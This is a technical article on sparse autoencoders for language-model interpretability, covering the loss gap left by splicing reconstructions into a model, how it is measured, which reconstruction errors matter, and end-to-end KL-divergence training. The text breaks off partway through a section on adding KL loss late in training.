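# Training methods that reduce the sparse autoencoder errors a language model is sensitive to

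## Sparse autoencoders and the loss gap they leave

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to rewrite each activation as a short sum of directions that a person might be able to interpret. The sum never matches the activation exactly, and when it replaces the activation inside the running model, the model predicts text worse, sometimes much worse than the closeness of the two vectors would suggest. Researchers have tried to reduce this damage with training methods that change how the SAE learns, add a second SAE, or alter the language model itself.

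### The residual stream and the dictionary

A transformer, the kind of network used in most current language models, carries one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) through its layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both compute an output from the current vector and add it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

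Single coordinates and single neurons seldom have one clear meaning. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction. On this account, the directions can overlap without much harm because only a few concepts are active on any one token. If this is right, it should be possible to rebuild any given activation from a few directions in a large set, and an SAE is trained to find such a set.

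Its encoder takes an activation x, subtracts a bias c, multiplies by a matrix W, adds a second bias b, and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. Its decoder multiplies the resulting code z by a matrix D and adds c back:

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction, and together the columns make up the dictionary. Each entry of z is a latent, and its value is how much of the corresponding direction goes into the sum. There are many times more latents than coordinates. The largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024), trained on GPT-4 activations, has 16 million latents.

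The standard training loss, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) set out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, whose average over many activations is the MSE. The second is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values, weighted by the coefficient λ. The L1 norm stands in for L0, the average number of latents active per token, because L0 changes in jumps and gives no gradient to train on. The columns of D must keep unit length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match. Neither term uses the language model's predictions.

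SAEs differ mostly in the function that sets values to zero. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction and no L1 term is needed. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 models, using a direct penalty on L0 and an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

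One reason to move away from the L1 penalty is shrinkage, meaning that the penalty makes latents systematically too small. Suppose a single latent has the correct value g. The SAE will give it the value f that minimises (g − f)² + λf, and setting the derivative to zero gives f = g − λ/2. With g = 1 and λ = 1, the latent is 1/2, although f = 1 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived a similar result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and pointed out that, because each latent loses a constant amount, the penalty weakens strong latents and eliminates any latent whose correct value is below that amount.

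Shrinkage is easy to measure and fairly easy to undo, but undoing it has limited benefit. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage and improved performance slightly, but left most of the gap to their Gated SAE, which applies the L1 penalty only to the choice of active latents and not to their size. They concluded that the Gated SAE's advantage comes mainly from better encoder and decoder directions, which correcting the sizes afterwards does not change.

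### Splicing in

Researchers usually test an SAE's fidelity to the model by splicing it in. They run the model on held-out text, replace each token's activation x at the SAE's layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare the cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

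The difference is the loss gap:

loss gap = loss with the SAE spliced in − loss of the original model

Papers also call the loss gap delta cross-entropy, delta LM loss or splice cost. Wright and Sharkey quote an early example from Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in which an SAE in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the gap was ln 40 − ln 25, or about 0.47 nats.

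The share of the activations' variance that an SAE explains is simpler to measure than the loss gap, but it can be high even when much is missing from the reconstruction. In many models a few coordinates have very large values, so nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. He et al. found that increasing the number of active latents generally reduced the loss gap but had little effect on explained variance. Errors of the same size can also raise the loss by different amounts. In Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, SAE errors raised the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size.

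The loss gap depends only on the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to the token that actually came next, so it can miss differences in their other predictions. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the first token is correct. Both models have the same loss even though their predictions differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference by summing, over all possible tokens, the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original to the spliced probability. In this example it is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.04 nats. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct token, so it is a natural training objective.

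### Loss recovered, and how it flatters

A gap of 0.3 nats means little to most readers, so papers usually convert it into a percentage. The most common one is loss recovered, which compares the gap with the damage done by wiping out the activation entirely:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss gap ÷ gap of the baseline)

The usual baseline is zero-ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. An SAE that always output zeros would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. The share of the gap closed is more useful for comparing training methods. It is the reduction in the loss gap divided by the gap before the method was applied.

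An example with invented losses shows how differently these numbers change. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50 nats. Splicing in an SAE raises the loss to 2.80, while a better-trained SAE with the same L0 raises it only to 2.62. The table also gives loss recovered against a milder baseline, which replaces every activation with the average activation.

| What the later layers receive | Loss (nats) | Loss gap | Loss recovered (zero baseline) | Loss recovered (mean baseline) |
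|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 2.50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| First SAE | 2.80 | 0.30 | 97% | 94% |
| Better SAE | 2.62 | 0.12 | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Average activation | 7.50 | 5.00 | 50% | 0% |
| Zeros | 12.50 | 10.00 | 0% | −100% |

The better SAE closes 60% of the loss gap left by the other SAE, but on the zero-ablation scale this is only an increase from 97% to 98.8%. The fourth row shows a more serious problem with the scale, because a vector that is the same for every token, and so carries no information about the text, still scores 50%. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model damages its predictions so badly that almost any other replacement scores well by comparison.

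The practice continues. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered against zero-ablation as its main functional check. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean vector as the baseline instead. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the loss gap next to the zero-ablation score, along with the relative reduction in the gap, which is the same quantity as the share closed. Without the original loss and the baseline loss, a reader cannot convert a recovery percentage back to nats or compare percentages between papers.

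Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the pretraining compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the spliced one. Their 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale, but with it spliced in, GPT-4's loss was equivalent to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both numbers can be true because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute grows. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a paper on a different problem in pretraining, has the conversion in a simple form. The compute needed to reach a loss L is

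C(L) = (K ÷ (L − F))^(1/a)

where F is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited compute, K sets the scale, and a is the rate at which loss falls. Put the invented losses into it, with an equally invented floor of 1.70 and a rate of 0.15. The model with the first SAE is then worth about 12% of the original compute, and with the better SAE about 39%. The improvement that barely registered as loss recovered now looks like a tripling. But the conversion is touchy: move the floor to 2.00 and leave the rest alone, and the first SAE drops from 12% to 4%.

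The 10% figure therefore depends on a scaling curve for the GPT-4 family and describes one SAE at one layer of a 2023 model, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. No equivalent for a newer model seems to have replaced it, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both still cite it as the measure of the problem.

### What the error does to an explanation

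People train SAEs to explain what a model does, and the loss gap limits how much they can explain. If the latents captured everything the later layers use, the spliced model would behave like the original. When it behaves like a much weaker model, some of what the original used to perform better must be in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. That part has no latents, and nobody knows how to interpret it.

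SAE errors are a direct problem for work on circuits, the small subnetworks that account for particular behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents. One of their tasks was verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They wrote every activation as x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is whatever it missed, and estimated how much each latent and each error term contributed to the model's choice. The errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped how well any circuit could do. Errors in the attention and MLP outputs mattered less. The circuit diagrams therefore include the errors as triangles, alongside rectangles for the latents. Latents can have labels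 such as "plural subject", but the triangles show only where an error contributed.

The circuits still had value, since crowdworkers found the latents considerably easier to interpret than neurons. With better SAEs, less of the total effect seemed to come from the error triangles. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which trains SAEs specialised in rare concepts, still has these triangles in its circuits. Circuits also tend to span several layers, and each SAE adds its own error. In *ReSAE* (2026), the best result for replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once was a loss of 2.398 nats, against 2.260 for the untouched model. That result used a k of 320 and the easier of two test modes. In the harder mode, later layers receive activations that earlier replacements have already changed.

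Using more active latents narrows the loss gap but reduces the sparsity that SAEs are meant to provide. A small gap also doesn't prove that the dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. Increasing width also has limits in practice. The MSE measurements from Gao and colleagues fit a curve much better when the curve includes a constant that does not shrink with SAE size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, take this as a sign that part of the error may remain however far SAEs are scaled.

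That leaves three ways to intervene. The first is to change the dictionary's objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) train the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and the spliced model's, which penalises errors when they change predictions. The second is to train another dictionary on the error while keeping the first fixed. The third is to fine-tune the language model around a fixed SAE so that its later layers work better with x̂.

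## Which reconstruction errors matter to the model

All three approaches distinguish the size of an SAE's error from how much it changes the model's predictions. The error on an activation x is e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and p(x) is the model's next-token distribution when the activation is x. The squared norm ‖e‖² measures the error's size, and the KL divergence of p(x̂) from p(x) measures its effect on the predictions. Functional error is the part of e that produces this effect. An error can be large but have almost no functional part, if it lies in directions that barely affect the output, or it can be small but almost entirely functional.

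### A formula for small errors

When the error is small, a short calculation gives the directions that matter. Hold x fixed and treat the KL divergence as a function of e:

KL(e) = Σ p(y|x) [log p(y|x) − log p(y|x − e)]

The sum runs over every possible next token y. At e = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero. Its slope there is zero too, because the KL divergence never goes below zero and so has a minimum at that point. The first term left in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

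KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

Here F is the matrix of second derivatives at e = 0, which is −Σ p ∇² log p. Let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to x. By the chain rule, ∇² log p = (∇²p)/p − ggᵀ. Multiplying by p and summing over tokens removes the ∇²p term, because probabilities always sum to one and the second derivative of a constant is zero. What remains is

F = Σ p(y|x) ggᵀ

which is the Fisher information matrix. In terms of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The middle factor is the Fisher matrix of the output, and multiplying by J on both sides pulls it back to the SAE's layer.

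Suppose an activation has two coordinates and F = diag(10, 0.1). The errors (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) both have a squared norm of 0.09, so their MSE is the same. But (0.3, 0) does ½ × 10 × 0.09 = 0.45 nats of damage, while (0, 0.3) does ½ × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0045 nats, a hundred times less. A larger error can also do less damage than a smaller one. The error (0.1, 0.9) has a squared norm of 0.82, about nine times that of (0.3, 0), but does only 0.09 nats of damage. Training on MSE would still favour (0.3, 0), which does about five times as much damage.

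The effect of an error e, ½eᵀFe, is half the sum of its squared components along the eigenvectors of F, each multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue. The functional error can then be defined as the components with large eigenvalues, though the distinction is a matter of degree because eigenvalues can take any value from zero upwards.

The formula applies to one activation and one prediction. When researchers splice in an SAE at every token, the errors at all positions form one long vector, and F gains entries linking different positions because attention moves information between them. Errors that would do little harm on their own can then add up.

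The loss gap would equal the KL divergence on average if real text were distributed exactly as the model predicts. Real text isn't, and an error can lower the loss on some tokens by accident, while any change in the model's output distribution makes the KL divergence positive.

### Why SAE errors are often too large for it

The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which is accurate only for small errors, and SAE errors are often not small. With 64 active latents, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on a range of models failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Taking square roots of these figures shows that, outside that direction, the typical error was 35% to 57% as large as an activation's typical deviation from the mean.

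Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved layer-6 activations of GPT-2 small along fixed directions by lengths from 0 to 101 and measured the KL divergence at each length. Two activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. Along the direction of an SAE's error, the output typically hardly changed at first, and then the divergence rose roughly in a straight line. If the relationship were quadratic, the divergence would quadruple each time the length doubled.

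Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found plateaus near the start of the same model. In one of their examples, the output barely changed until they had rotated the activation by 40 degrees. Random vectors used in place of real activations had no such plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, assembled artificial activations from SAE latents. These had no such plateau either, even after the researchers matched some of the latents' statistics and geometry. A list of active latents therefore doesn't seem to capture everything that creates the plateaus.

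Around a real activation, then, F describes the flat middle of the plateau and may give little information about where the plateau ends. The formula still helps explain how errors of equal size can do unequal damage, but it is poor at predicting the damage a particular SAE will do. To predict that, it's safer to run the spliced model and measure the KL divergence directly, as end-to-end training does at every step.

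### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

By the same formula, a random error e that is equally likely to point in any direction has an expected effect of ½‖e‖² times the average eigenvalue of F. If an SAE's errors have a larger effect than random errors of the same length, they lie in directions to which the model is more sensitive than average.

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction increased both KL divergence and loss roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, it increased KL divergence only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much. The ratio may be higher in the residual stream because replacing it replaces the outputs of every earlier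 layer at once.

Neither shrinkage nor accumulation across tokens explained why SAE errors did more damage than random ones. When Gurnee shortened the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Gurnee also replaced the activation at only one token, because SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might resemble each other and accumulate in a way that independent random errors would not. This lowered the damage for both kinds of error, but the SAE's error still had more than twice the effect of the random error on that token's prediction.

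Individual errors vary widely around these averages. When Gurnee compared individual reconstruction errors with 500 random errors of the same length, many were about as harmful as the random ones and many were far worse. Some tokens had especially harmful errors at several layers, but these tokens followed no obvious pattern, and rare tokens were no worse on average than common ones.

Gurnee also suspected that the random-error baseline made SAE errors look unusually harmful, because activations don't spread evenly in all directions. If they occupied only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, and the other 500 had little effect on the output, a random error would put half its squared length, on average, into dimensions that barely matter. In the two-coordinate example, a random error of length 0.3 that splits its squared length evenly between the coordinates, on average, has an effect of 0.23 nats. The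 SAE error (0.3, 0) has an effect of 0.45 nats, about twice as large. But suppose real activations vary mostly along the first coordinate, and the random errors put nine tenths of their squared length there to match. Their effect rises to 0.41 nats, close to that of the SAE error.

Heimersheim and Mendel had tried to correct for this by drawing random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. But they perturbed each original activation towards a random one, which also subtracted some of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction alone makes a perturbation considerably more harmful, so comparing such perturbations with SAE errors would be unfair. They instead used the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with matching covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its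 finding that directions towards real activations are especially sensitive.

With the new baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked unusual. Their average KL divergence was generally close to that of the random errors, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with different values of L0. Other layers varied considerably, and the paper does not explain why. Engels and colleagues later described the effect as disappearing under the new baseline, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results. Both sides of the dispute used GPT-2 small, so neither result establishes what happens in larger models.

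The reply undermines the idea that SAE training pushes errors into unusually harmful directions, but the loss gap is the same size whichever baseline one chooses. The new baseline uses the difference between two activations. If activations are sums of concept directions, this difference adds concepts from one unrelated text and subtracts concepts from another, so an SAE error that does as much damage for its length is still serious.

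### The part of the error that is predictable

Another way to look for harmful errors is to split the error into components and test each one. Engels and colleagues split it into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. They took published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error e and a linear probe from x to ‖e‖² on 150,000 of these, then tested both on the rest.

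The probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared norm. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and the paper's summary figure is about half. The error's size is evidently easier to predict than its direction. Large SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

The sparsity limit is one reason a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the same activation x that the SAE encodes. Gurnee points out that GPT-2 small's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so encoding a token's exact position could take 20 active latents. An SAE might reasonably use those latents for something else. If it leaves out a whole subspace, its error there is the projection of x onto that subspace, a linear function of x. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, but the predicted error would then have a cosine similarity with x close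 to 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

Linear error is the predicted part, and nonlinear error is the remainder. In middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 have less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. The proposed explanation is that linear error is mostly concepts the dictionary hasn't learned and dense structure that no sparse code could capture, while nonlinear error is mostly mistakes the SAE introduces.

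To test this, they used SAE reconstructions in place of real activations, because every direction in a reconstruction is known, and ran them through the SAE again. They added noise either to the input, to imitate dense structure, or to the output, to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two quantities correlated with the corresponding noise at 0.98 and 0.90. This supports the estimation method, though real activations may not have the same structure as the simulation. SAEs trained separately on each component gave further evidence that the components differ.

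Engels and colleagues found that, at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, linear and nonlinear error each affected the loss about as much as their size predicted. They spliced in x̂ plus the linear error, then x̂ plus the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the loss gap each addition closed. They compared each result with a prediction based only on the component's size, using both its norm and the variance it accounted for. Linear error may have mattered slightly more than predicted, the opposite of what one would expect if the SAE's own mistakes, the nonlinear error, were the main problem.

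This is evidence against the view that one component is harmful and the other is noise, but damage could still be concentrated in particular directions within both. Suppose F = diag(10, 0.1, 10, 0.1), with a linear error of (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) and a nonlinear error of (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3). The two errors are the same size and do equal damage, so the test would find damage in proportion to size. Yet 99% of the total damage comes from the first and third coordinates. Splitting the error by predictability can't reveal this concentration because the split doesn't use the model's output.

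*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum post, reports more concentrated damage in a smaller Gemma 2 model. Removing the residual-stream errors completely destroyed the performance of a verb-agreement circuit, and restoring a narrow group of SAE latents in the middle-to-late layers completely repaired it. For this task, the errors' important effects seem to pass through a few later latents. The post suggests that the errors might contain intermediate representations that the model spreads across layers, but its experiments didn't confirm this, and one grammatical task is limited evidence for a general account.

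### Equal error, different information

If errors of equal size can have different effects, an SAE might be trained to favour some errors over others. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) studies this for linear readouts, which are sets of weights fitted to predict some quantity from an activation, such as whether a passage is in French. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights by a factor λ. The distortion is the squared difference between the two readouts' predictions.

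The paper proves that MSE and L0 don't determine which readouts survive. For every λ above zero, there are two reconstructions of the same activations, using the same dictionary, with equal squared error and equal L0, such that each preserves some readout better than the other. Two activations are enough to show it:

| | First activation | Second activation | Squared error | Distortion of readout 1 | Distortion of readout 2 |
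|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Reconstruction B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.037 |

Readout 1 should give 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and readout 2 should give the reverse. Both reconstructions use one active latent per activation. With λ = 0.5, the ridge prediction for an activation of length t, when the correct answer is 1, is t²/(t² + 1). This is 0.5 for the original length of 1 and 0.692 for a length of 1.5. The squared difference is 0.037. A and B have the same average distortion, so even that measure doesn't show which readout was preserved.

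The proposition only shows that such cases exist. To test whether trained SAEs can also lower readout distortion without reconstructing less accurately, Deshpande added a penalty on that distortion to the usual MSE objective. On synthetic data, the penalty targeted readouts from a subspace of weak signals that ordinary training might neglect. It reduced distortion on new targets from that subspace in all ten runs, by about a quarter overall, and did not measurably worsen reconstruction.

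The main experiment used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and gave equal weight to all possible readouts. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in their training objective. The new penalty reduced readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% and very slightly lowered MSE, so distortion could be reduced without increasing MSE or the target L0. It also made each training step about 21% slower. Among readouts of random targets, 67% to 69% were clearly better with the new objective, and 9% to 10% were clearly better with plain MSE.

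Preserving a readout is different from removing functional error, because Deshpande refits the readout after compression, while the later layers of a language model keep their old weights. Deshpande also shows that rotating every activation in the same way leaves the predictions of all the refitted readouts unchanged. The information is still there, but the later layers would receive it in the wrong coordinates, and the model would presumably fail. This is why the objective keeps the MSE term, and Deshpande explicitly avoids interpreting the readout penalty as a Fisher metric.

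When Deshpande spliced these SAEs into the unchanged model, the KL divergence on ordinary text was only 1% to 2.6% lower than with plain MSE, although readouts had improved by 11%. Deshpande also tested indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The original model got 99.7% of these prompts right. In all three pairs, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the SAE trained with the readout penalty than with the one trained on plain MSE.

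The evidence comes from only one layer of one small model, so it's hard to know how common such reversals are. But they matter for any objective that averages over ordinary text, including KL divergence. Uncommon kinds of sentences have little effect on the average, so an SAE can reduce its functional error overall and still increase it on the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

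## Training the dictionary to match the model's output

End-to-end training, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues introduced in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), replaces the MSE with the KL divergence between the original and the spliced model's output. It more than halved the loss gap in a small model, but it slowed training and ruled out several shortcuts that reduce the compute needed to train SAEs. Most later work has tried to get the benefit with less compute.

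### One training step

Each step uses a passage of text and an SAE at one layer, l, of the model:

1. Run the original model on the passage and keep, for every token, the activation x at layer l and the next-token distribution p.
2. Encode and decode each x with the SAE to get x̂.
3. Splice in x̂ at every token and run the remaining layers to get a new distribution p̂.
4. Compute the KL divergence between p and p̂ and add a sparsity penalty.
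5. Backpropagate from the output, through the remaining layers, to x̂ and then into the SAE. Update the SAE's weights and leave the model's weights alone.

Backpropagation passes the SAE the gradient of the loss with respect to its reconstruction x̂. For MSE this gradient is 2(x̂ − x), so each coordinate is corrected in proportion to its own error. For the KL divergence it is approximately F(x̂ − x) when the error is small, where F is the Fisher matrix. If F = diag(10, 0.1) and the error is 0.3 in each coordinate, MSE gives both coordinates a gradient of 0.6, while the KL divergence gives 3 for the first and 0.03 for the second. An SAE with few latents, trained on the KL divergence, will therefore learn to reconstruct the first coordinate and neglect the second. Training doesn't require computing F, because backpropagation computes the gradient directly, even for large errors where the formula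 is inaccurate.

Freezing the model ensures that the SAE describes the original network. If the model were trained too, its later layers could adjust to whatever the SAE produced. Braun and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues (2023), who trained sparse codebooks end to end but also had to train the model's parameters to get adequate performance.

The paper compares three losses. The local loss is the standard one, squared error plus an L1 penalty, here weighted by φ. The two end-to-end losses drop the squared error:

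end-to-end loss = KL(p̂, p) + φ‖z‖₁

end-to-end-plus-downstream loss = KL(p̂, p) + φ‖z‖₁ + (β ÷ (L − l)) Σ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

Here φ is a sparsity coefficient λ divided by the number of coordinates, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the layers k after the SAE. The activations at layer k are xₖ in the original model and x̂ₖ in the spliced model. The notation KL(p̂, p) doesn't specify which distribution weights the sum over tokens, but the choice hardly matters for small errors because both versions have the same quadratic approximation.

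Braun and colleagues left the error at the SAE's own layer out of both end-to-end losses so that the SAE could drop whatever the later layers don't use. A spliced model might still reach the right output in an unusual way, for example by relying on a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else. The downstream term makes this harder by penalising changes to the later activations, though it may also push the SAE to keep some information that has little effect on the output.

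The extra term adds settings to tune. For the downstream version, the researchers halved the KL term and set β to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10. They say they didn't iterate much on this loss and that other weightings would probably work better.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with all three losses on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, just before layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero). Each SAE started with 46,080 latents, or 60 per coordinate, and was trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, about 410 million tokens. They varied λ to get a curve of loss gap against L0 for each method.

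At layer 6, both end-to-end methods had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss gap at the same L0. The comparison covers L0 values from 50 to 300, because the loss rises steeply below 50, and a code for a 768-coordinate vector is no longer very sparse above 300.

The same advantage can go towards sparsity. To reach a gap of about 0.145 nats at layer 6, the local SAE needed 69.4 active latents per token and the end-to-end SAE only 27.5. The paper also lists individual SAEs from each layer, some with similar loss gaps and some with similar L0:

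| Layer | Similar in | Local: L0, gap in nats | End-to-end: L0, gap | With downstream term: L0, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gap | 73.5, 0.016 | 33.4, 0.020 | 36.2, 0.015 |
| 2 | L0 | 18.4, 0.101 | 18.6, 0.043 | 17.9, 0.039 |
| 6 | Gap | 69.4, 0.144 | 27.5, 0.145 | 36.8, 0.124 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8, 0.228 | 39.7, 0.099 | 36.8, 0.124 |
| 10 | Gap | 162.7, 0.122 | 62.3, 0.131 | 70.2, 0.144 |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9, 0.202 | 62.3, 0.131 | 70.2, 0.144 |

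At similar L0, the end-to-end SAE's gap is 57% smaller than the local SAE's at layers 2 and 6, but only 35% smaller at layer 10. The 35% figure understates the improvement because the end-to-end SAE's L0 is about 13 lower at that layer. The end-to-end SAEs also use fewer latents over the whole dataset. Among the layer-6 SAEs with similar gaps, about 26,000 latents were active at least once in the local SAE, 22,000 in the end-to-end SAE, and 15,000 in the SAE trained with the downstream term.

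Some of this economy comes from how the SAEs treat one direction at layer 10. This direction accounts for more of the variance than any other, mostly because the first token of each passage has an enormous value along it. The local SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while the SAE with the downstream term had two there. To test whether the model needed this detail, Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction with one from unrelated text at every position except the first. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, smaller than for any of the other leading directions they tried. Because variation along this direction contributed to MSE, the local SAE had used hundreds of latents to represent it, even though it had almost no functional effect.

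Extra compute doesn't explain the advantage. Enlarging the local SAE to 100 latents per coordinate, or doubling its training data, did not noticeably change its curve. The researchers also chose the architecture to suit the local SAE and reused it for the others, which if anything favours the local SAE. But that baseline was a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, which TopK and other designs have since outperformed, so a current local SAE would be harder to beat.

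Judging a method by the quantity it optimises is also awkward, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. They reasonably reply that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that. But once an SAE has trained on the KL divergence, a small loss gap is weaker evidence that it has found what the model uses, since it may have found another way to produce the same output. SAEs trained with the plain end-to-end loss do change the later activations considerably and learn different directions from different random seeds.

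Training time depended on the layer. On one A100 graphics processor, layer 2 took 3 hours 45 minutes with the local loss and 12 hours 24 minutes end to end. Layer 10 took 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes, respectively. At an early layer, local training runs less of the model and end-to-end training backpropagates through more of it, so the ratio is largest there. Overall, the paper reports that end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The downstream term added only four to eight minutes, because the spliced model computes the later activations anyway.

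These 2024 results come from GPT-2 small, which was already five years old. The researchers repeated the main comparison on a model with one million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and found a similar improvement. This makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to GPT-2 small, but it doesn't show that the gain would be as large in a model with billions of parameters.

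### What end-to-end training rules out

The computational burden is also worse for larger models than the timings on GPT-2 small suggest. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) identifies three ways to make training more efficient that are routine with MSE but impossible when the loss depends on the model's output.

With an MSE loss, each activation is a separate training example, so researchers can mix activations from thousands of texts in one batch. They can't shuffle individual activations this way with a KL loss, because the prediction at one token depends through attention on the reconstructions at earlier tokens, and the SAE has to process whole passages. Neighbouring activations resemble each other, so the batch is less varied. Earlier work on Gemma models had found that shuffling improves SAEs.

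End-to-end training also can't rely on cached activations alone, because it depends on how the model responds to each SAE's current reconstruction, which changes with every update. When SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations, a lab that wants several widths and sparsities can run the language model once, save the activations and train every SAE on them.

The last saving is that collecting activations from the middle of a model doesn't require running the second half, whereas computing a KL divergence requires running the whole model.

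Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs this way at a middle layer takes up to 48 times as much compute for collecting activations. Two forward passes and a backward pass take about four times as much compute as one forward pass, running the whole model instead of half doubles that, and repeating the work for each SAE multiplies it by six. A careful implementation would need less, because the layers before the SAE give the same result in both forward passes and backpropagation can stop once it reaches the SAE.

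The 48-fold figure also leaves out the computation needed to update the SAE, which is the same for every loss. This probably explains why Braun and colleagues saw a much smaller slowdown. Their SAEs had about 71 million weights, more than half as many as GPT-2 small, so the SAE accounted for much of the computation in each step whatever the loss. When the language model is far bigger than the SAE, running the model takes up most of the computation.

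### KL only at the end

Karvonen's solution is to train on MSE in the usual way, with all the usual savings, and to add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. SAE training typically uses between 250 million and 5 billion tokens, so this final stage is 0.5% to 10% of the total. The loss during that stage is

loss = ½(MSE + α × KL), with α = MSE ÷ KL

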